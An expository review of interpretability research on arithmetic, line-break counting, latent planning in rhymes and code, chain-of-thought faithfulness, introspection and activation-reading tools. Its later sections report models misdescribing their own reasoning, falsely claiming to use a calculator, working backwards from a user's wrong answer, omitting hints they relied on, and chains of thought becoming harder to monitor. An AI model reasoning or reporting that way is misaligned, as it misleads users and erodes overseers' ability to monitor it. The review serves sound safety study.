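Research on open models has produced two accounts of arithmetic that seem to disagree. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each favour some answers over others. They studied four models on prompts like "226 – 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced each one's activation in turn with its value from a different calculation. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce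 the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to get the calculations right.

One of these neurons responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 – 68, it therefore slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and neurons that follow other rules raise it further. The group matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. Their criterion was fairly loose, because it required only a little over 60% overlap between the inputs that activated a neuron and those the rule covered.

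Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that a model's activations for a number $a$ approximately contain these parts:

$$a, \qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The first part grows steadily with $a$, while each cosine and sine pair puts $a$ on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers, so together they trace a helix. On this account, the model adds by rotation, using a method called the "Clock" algorithm. To add 36 and 59 when $T$ is 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, which puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These sum to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. When $T$ is 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the same calculation gives 342 degrees, the position of 95. But neighbouring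 numbers on that circle are so close together that a little noise would leave only a rough estimate.

The evidence that models use the helix is good. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and used it to construct activations for the rest. These worked better than those from a standard statistical method, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work at all. Removing the helix from a layer harmed addition about as much as removing the whole layer. But the helix was not enough for some other tasks with numbers, so models must also represent numbers in other ways.

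Both groups studied Pythia-6.9B, so different models can't explain the disagreement. But much of it disappears because one account mainly covers how the model stores numbers, and the other the neurons that use them. For example, a neuron for sums that end in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and this pattern could come from the circle with $T = 10$. Claude's two paths also resemble a rough and a precise version of the rotation method, but some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers that start with 9, don't fit the helix well.

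The accounts conflict over whether models calculate with a single procedure or a collection of heuristics. Removing the helix can't settle this, because it would also disrupt heuristics that relied on it. Anthropic's results favour heuristics, since almost no feature in Claude represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

### Counting characters

Models also calculate when they write ordinary text. Emails, code and scanned articles often have a maximum line width, so to predict a line break, a model must work out whether the next word fits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit. The model isn't told the line width or the length of each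 token.

Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line contains. A head in effect multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different part of the range, and their outputs add up to a more accurate count.

Ten features represent the character count. Their ranges overlap, so usually two are active at once. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the points formed a twisting curve, similar to a helix, that lay almost entirely in six dimensions. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinct, and a separate direction for each count would need 150 dimensions.

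The curve also lets attention heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve. In a simplified version where both curves are circles, a head that rotates one of them by an angle $\delta$ gives the attention score:

$$\text{score} \propto \cos\big(\theta\,(w - n) - \delta\big)$$

Here $n$ is the count, $w$ is the width and $\theta$ is the angle per character. The score is highest when the number of characters left, $w - n$, equals $\delta/\theta$, so the head detects a particular distance from the end of the line. If the count and width were represented along straight lines, the score would depend on the product of $n$ and $w$, which has no peak near the end. A single head gives almost the same output for 5 characters left as for 17, so Claude combines several heads with different rotations.

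In its later layers, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. This makes it easy to separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The researchers could change whether Claude broke the line by replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count. They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point for the count. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted the attention of these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mostly related to code.

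The ten features and the curve describe the same representation, but the curve is much simpler. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding a computation through separate features a "complexity tax". They still needed the features to find the curve, because their first attempts with probes alone had failed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extends the experiment to openly available models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

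### An unstated diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When they asked for one other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. Its other likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention.

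Features for pre-eclampsia were nevertheless active. Their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure, and they activated features for the two signs. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, another possible diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

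The new answer is good evidence that the unstated diagnosis affected the original answer. It is less clear that the diagnosis itself made the difference, because some of the suppressed features respond to discussions of pre-eclampsia's symptoms. Suppressing those features could have directly made "visual disturbances" less likely.

This was also a textbook case, and others were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure were active for understandable reasons, but those for another heart condition received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. They concluded that it uses many heuristics in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

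### Why several mechanisms at once?

All these computations use several mechanisms in parallel. One likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a crude rule can slightly improve the prediction even without a complete method. The way models learn arithmetic fits this explanation. Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristics already accounted for most of a model's correct answers early in training, and then gradually developed into their final form. They found no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

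Parallel mechanisms make experiments harder to interpret. When a model adds two numbers, each path supplies information that the other lacks, so disabling one produces a revealing wrong answer, such as 98. But when a memorised link and two-step reasoning lead to the same answer, one can compensate for the loss of the other, as some attention heads did in GPT-2 small. Yang and colleagues therefore designed their tests to detect two-step reasoning even when another path had more influence on the answer.

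## Do models plan what they will write?

To complete a sentence with "Austin" or "95", a model only has to work out the next few characters. A rhyming line is harder to write one token at a time, because its last word has to fit both the rhyme and the meaning. A model could choose that word in advance and write towards it, or improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end. Both methods can produce the same poem, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

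### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a definition that researchers can test. Suppose a model has read a text up to position $n$. It is planning if its activations contain a representation of some later token or concept $t$ that has two effects:

1. It causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k > 1$ (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write words before $t$ that lead up to it (backward planning).

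The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already have an active "Austin" feature at the word "Texas", and removing that feature may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" either way, so the feature doesn't shape the word in between.

A successful probe doesn't meet either condition. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no plan.

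### Information that is useful later

Models also compute information early that helps them predict later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for this. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it is useless for predicting the next one. In the "breadcrumbs" case, the information that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later.

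Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later positions read from earlier ones through attention. An error at position $j$ therefore adjusts the computation at every earlier position $i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, the training signal is:

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models using only the gradient terms with $i = j$, so training did not reward computation at one position for helping predictions at later ones. The difference between a myopic model's loss and an ordinary model's therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

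The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model received a random number at each position, and at random positions it had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and output the sum. The ordinary model learned to compute each sine as soon as the number arrived and add them up when needed. When 30% of positions required a sum, its loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

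On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A small model with the GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens reached only 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size.

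Pre-caching alone does not amount to planning. In the artificial task, the model computed the sines for a later calculation, but they did not represent an output it was going to write, and they did not change its outputs in the meantime. Pre-caching also does not seem to explain why probes can predict upcoming tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features useful for the next token.

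### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, with features for the rhyme and the topic together promoting "rabbit" only at the end of the line.

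The attribution graph traced the output "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These features were active only at the line break, and they later promoted the output "rabbit".

The team then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in the text, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

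The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", a line that led up to the other candidate, "habit". This result meets the second condition of the definition, because changing the planned word also changed the structure of the line.

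To see whether this worked beyond one couplet, the team added the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For instance, after a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" or "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", but each leads naturally to its ending.

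The 70% measures how often researchers could impose a plan, not how often Claude makes one. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the cross-layer transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or that Claude may not always plan.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the same first line, which it completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for SAE features that promoted a word the model had not yet written. They counted such a feature as evidence of planning only if suppressing it removed the planned word from the output and changed both the next token and at least one other token before the planned word.

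No features passed this test for the couplet. Those that promoted "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote the word. The circuit combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, which responded to "had to grab". Gemma therefore seems to have improvised a good rhyme, although the SAEs could have missed a plan, just as the transcoder may have missed one in Claude.

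The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. Of 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither. Some cases were unclear because the supposed goal already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing the feature made the model write nonsense.

In one of the planning cases, the model had to write Python code that sorts pairs by their second element, which is element 1 because Python counts from zero. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model had written the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket without adding the rule, so the program sorted the pairs wrongly. This fits the definition, but the feature might represent the instruction to use the second element rather than the digit the model was about to write. Suppressing it would then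 have made the model lose part of the task, with the same result.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Other researchers looked for planning without extracting features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of many first lines with each rhyme and added the difference:

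$$x' = x + 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

When they did this at the last word of the first line, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

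Changing the rhyme by altering activations at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning on its own. Any model has to get the rhyme from that word, even if it uses it only when it reaches the end of the second line, so the intervention would work whether or not the model plans ahead.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers took the second lines that each model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the line towards a new rhyme, the models chose a word with that rhyme more often than chance. The earlier words in the line must therefore have made the rhyme more likely.

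Hanna and Ameisen got a less favourable result for Qwen-3 models. They steered a model towards a new rhyme, removed the last word of the line it wrote, and had it complete the line again while still steering it. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the words it had written under steering than after the words of the original line. But they left the first line in place, and both that line and the steering push the model towards a particular rhyme regardless of the words in between. This may have hidden a small effect of those words, which the test by Maar and colleagues was better able to detect.

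In the Qwen circuits, the model began the second line with little planning. Features that detected the approaching end of the line then made attention heads attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. A few circuits also contained features for a particular upcoming word, such as a "night" feature that could be active before the model wrote "in the night".

Claude's features were at the line break, and Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether open models also use that position. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one to the other. The table gives the share of second lines that took the other rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer:

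| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, a few attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and later layers read it from there. Replacing the information that just five heads copied redirected 57% of the lines. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but steering with ten rhymes gave the same pattern. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

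Probes could also detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models made almost no use of that information there. Probes alone would therefore have suggested that all three model families plan their rhymes.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the position test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders. Steering worked only at the end of the prompt, next to the word the model was about to write. Random features also had their largest effects there, so the position is weak evidence about planning. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the model write a whole line, the added word usually appeared as the first word of the line, and the rhyme didn't change.

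The transcoders may have lacked the right features, so Jacopin also replaced the entire residual stream at the line break with the one from a poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence that these small models don't keep the rhyme at the line break, but Jacopin doesn't claim to refute the result for Claude, a much larger model.

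### Does planning grow with scale?

One simple test of planning is whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an". In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on the word after it. Hanna and Ameisen gave such sentences to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The other three did better the larger they were, and the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

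Features for "accountant" were already active before the models chose "a" or "an". Setting such features to zero made the models choose "an" less often, and multiplying them by five corrected many errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Most of this effect must be indirect, passing through other features such as those for saying "a" or "an", because it was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed.

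Hanna and Ameisen also found this mechanism in sentences like "there is 1 dog left". They cite this against the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and so has nothing to plan, since "is 1" is hardly a unit. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number in such sentences but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

These results support the claim that short-range planning increases with scale within one model family. The evidence from rhymes is less uniform. Maar and colleagues found that larger models generally scored higher on their measures of planning, and Ma and Rui found that the rhyme was easier to decode at the line break in larger models. But the line break has no causal role in Gemma-3-12B, a strong one in Gemma-3-27B and none in a Llama model more than twice as large. Nobody has established why Gemma-3-27B is different.

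How a model is trained may also affect whether it plans. When a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the right word even if the model predicted the wrong one. A model that fails to predict "an" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake doesn't carry over to the next prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may put more pressure on it to plan.

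Comparing models before and after instruction tuning gives this idea some indirect support. Maar and colleagues found more planning in the tuned versions. In the study by Nainani and colleagues, the untuned Gemma model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It also had features for planned tokens, but sometimes planned towards the wrong token. The researchers had selected tasks that the tuned model could solve, which favours that model, and there were few tasks.

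### From one line to a paragraph

In the couplets that Ma and Rui used, the rhyme came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. A paragraph can be twenty times as long, and an extended task can be far longer. Safety researchers are interested in these longer plans because a model that could hold one without writing it down might pursue a goal that nobody could detect by reading its output.

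There is no obvious technical barrier to planning a whole essay. Attention can reach back over all the earlier text, so a model could store a goal at one position and use it hundreds of tokens later. But planning is unusually easy in a couplet, because the position of the rhyme is roughly fixed and only a few words will fit. An argument or a story rarely depends on one particular word, and the model can change direction after every sentence, so a coherent essay is not evidence that the model planned it as a whole.

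Ma and Rui trained probes to predict exact upcoming tokens in general text, and by eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. The same type of probe did far better on rhymes at that distance, so the look-ahead in couplets seems to be a response to the task. However, a plan for a paragraph would more likely concern its topic or conclusion, which these probes were not trained to detect.

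Hanna and Ameisen describe two studies that looked for that kind of information. Pochinkov (2025) tried to decode a paragraph's topic from a model's activations just before the model began writing it. Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict properties of a model's story from its activations on the prompt. Neither result shows planning in the sense used here, since the earlier text may already determine what comes next. For example, a request for a sad story lets a probe predict a sad story whether or not the model has planned one. A stronger test would change the represented topic at the start of a paragraph and check whether the sentences leading up to the paragraph's conclusion changed to fit the new topic.

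Experiments on artificial tasks suggest that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's activations reveal about its later outputs. In models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, the activations mostly contained information about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, they also contained a good deal of information about tokens further ahead. This evidence is also correlational, and it comes from models that were each trained for a single task.

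The evidence that a model's plan changes the words leading up to the planned ones therefore covers only short phrases, lines of verse and brief pieces of code. A possible exception is a written argument that a model builds backwards from an answer the user suggested, but there the goal comes from the prompt rather than from the model.

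## Do models explain their own reasoning truthfully?

Researchers don't take a language model's description of its own reasoning at face value, though accurate descriptions would make much of the work of tracing circuits unnecessary. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the attribution graph for that answer contained the features described earlier, some of which estimate the size of the sum while others look up its last digit.

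The model learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions, and it learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text. Nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method, so the mismatch doesn't require any intent to mislead.

The model also gave that explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads its own steps as it continues, so the steps can influence the answer but aren't guaranteed to.

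### Three traced chains of thought

Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in the same model. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64, so the written step was faithful.

In the second, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing, but the researchers couldn't rule out a computation that their method had missed. Even a guess can use some knowledge of cosines. A guess near 1 or −1 has better odds than one near 0, because about 41% of angles have a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8, although those values make up only a fifth of the range.

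In the third example, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to features for 0.8. Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as a step towards that answer. The true cosine is about 0.76 if 23423 is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way.

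Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the answer the user suggested. The chain of thought consistently ended at the suggested number for the cosine, but for the square root the model always found that the root of 64 is 8 and ended at the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

The graphs don't explain why Claude used the hint. It must have attended to the user's 4, but attribution graphs don't show what directs a model's attention. The researchers suggest that features for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, might be involved, but they found no evidence of this in the graphs. They also had a clear idea of what they would find when they chose the prompts, so an auditor with no particular suspicion would have a harder job. Three examples also can't establish whether unfaithful reasoning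 generally leaves a recognisable trace.

### How often reasoning models mention a hint

Varying a hint requires no access to a model's internals, so researchers can repeat the test on many questions. A team at Anthropic did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, which are models that developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that study and extends its design to other models. The model answers a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one. If its answer changes to the one the hint points to, the hint counts as having influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this:

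$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before the improvement levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

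Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently do better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Anthropic reported for it. Young says the likely reasons are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's study, and the new test accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

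The choice of judge also matters a lot. In Young's main method, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords such as "professor" and counted any match as acknowledging the hint. Only the remaining cases went to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claims | Rate, judged by Sonnet 4 | Rate, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
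| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of these cases Sonnet 4 did not judge that the models' reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can therefore mention a hint without stating that the hint decided the answer.

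People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and never in its final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may be partly because final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it mentions a hint.

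*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues in the prompt that influenced their answers significantly more often than models without reasoning training, even after accounting for false positives.

All these rates measure omissions. A model could mention every hint and still misdescribe its computation, as Claude did with 36 + 59. The tests also use questions that a model may be able to answer without writing out any steps. When a task is too hard for a single forward pass, the answer is more likely to depend on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues, whom Young cites, tested this dependence by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. Baker and colleagues argue that even an incomplete chain of thought can be useful to a safety monitor if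 it usually reveals bad behaviour. This usefulness can decline, though. According to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models.

### Asking a model what it notices

It is hard to check what a model reports about its own state when nobody knows what that state is. Researchers can get around this by creating the state themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did so with nine Claude models, in work that Anthropic first published in October 2025. To get a direction for a concept $c$, such as "bread", he recorded the activation $h_c$ just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

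$$v_c = h_c - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}$$

He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added $v_c$ to the residual stream while the model read the question and answered. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

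Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, with a success rate of about 20%. That rate was measured at the most effective layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and at the best injection strength, so it is close to the highest the method could produce. Without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests raised many more false alarms. Models without any assistant training had success rates no higher than their false-alarm rates.

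Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The injection might just make the model more likely to answer "yes", but it didn't have that effect on unrelated yes-or-no questions. Or it might make the model want to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect it would be the easiest way to bring it up. So he invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still reported the injected thought in 9 of 50 trials. The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection.

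In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", into the model's response after an unrelated sentence and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that it was an accident. When he injected the direction for "bread" before the word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for choosing it. Injecting the direction after the word had no effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge what it intended, which is a limited form of introspection, but the reason it gave was false.

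Later work gives more support to the finding that models can detect an introduced concept than to the finding that they can name it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, and traced the ability largely to the training that turns a model into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could tell that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". In both studies, the models were reporting a disturbance that researchers had introduced, which is different from explaining the cause of an ordinary answer and probably easier.

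### Which concepts a model can put into words

Whether a model can report a concept may depend on how it represents it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts that it was ready to express. They used a new tool called the Jacobian lens, which works like the logit lens but first applies a correction for what the remaining layers usually do:

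$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position or a later one, $t'$. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts. $W_U$ is the unembedding, and "norm" is the model's usual normalisation. A word scores highly if, across many contexts, this kind of activation tends to make the model say it, either immediately or later in the text. If $J_\ell$ left the activation unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

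In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Midway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", but the output contained only the sentence.

The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction. To test whether the model's reports depend on these directions, the researchers took an activation for a concept, obtained much as Lindsey had done, and split it in two. One part was the best approximation using 16 word directions, which typically accounted for 6–7% of the activation's variance. The other part was everything else. They scaled both parts to the same strength, asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and then tried to use each part to replace the model's choice with another. The replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with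 the first part and 5% with the second. Using the word directions on their own worked in 88% of trials.

Some of this difference follows from the method. The lens selects directions that tend to make the model say a particular word, so they should be good at changing which word it says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some relationship of this kind. The more informative result is that most of what the model encodes about a sport had almost no effect on its ability to name the sport.

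A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude continued a passage in the past tense, the word "past" never appeared in the readings. It did appear when the team asked Claude when the events in the same passage took place. This fits the arithmetic example, in which an older Claude model used a method it didn't describe.

The lens may also help explain false reports. When the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, the most likely next word was "elephant", although they had injected nothing. That word had already appeared in the lens at a comma in the user's question. When they injected "lightning" into the question instead, the model reported lightning. The model therefore seems to take its answer partly from whatever the lens shows at that point in the text.

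The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of the information the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. The researchers compare only the functions and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Apart from some extensions, their lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and they describe it as an approximation. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which checks the tool but not the larger claims about Claude.

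### Training a model to describe activations

Researchers can also train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Pan and colleagues introduced this method, called LatentQA, in 2024. The training questions have known answers, for example because the text that produced the activations contained a particular instruction.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation, and found that this made them better at answering unfamiliar questions. In one demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned a model to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the goal and the secret word.

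A correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle has read the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the problem of text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activation and answers from that. For example, given an activation from the Dallas prompt, an oracle could recover the word "Dallas" and infer that the state is Texas, even if the original model had used only a memorised link to Austin. The paper improves the oracles by giving them activations from several layers and positions and by using better training conversations, but says a better training task would probably help most.

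LatentQA and the oracles depend on questions whose answers researchers already know. The natural language autoencoders described earlier avoid this, because they only have to produce a description from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

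$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the real activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders scored about 0.3–0.4 after initial training on summaries of text written by another Claude model, and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

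Because the two halves of the autoencoder train together, good reconstruction could come from a private code between them. To check, the group paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also compared the descriptions with the text the model had been reading. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to verify individual claims. Statements about the model's own reasoning can't be checked against the text, so the group tested some of them with other methods.

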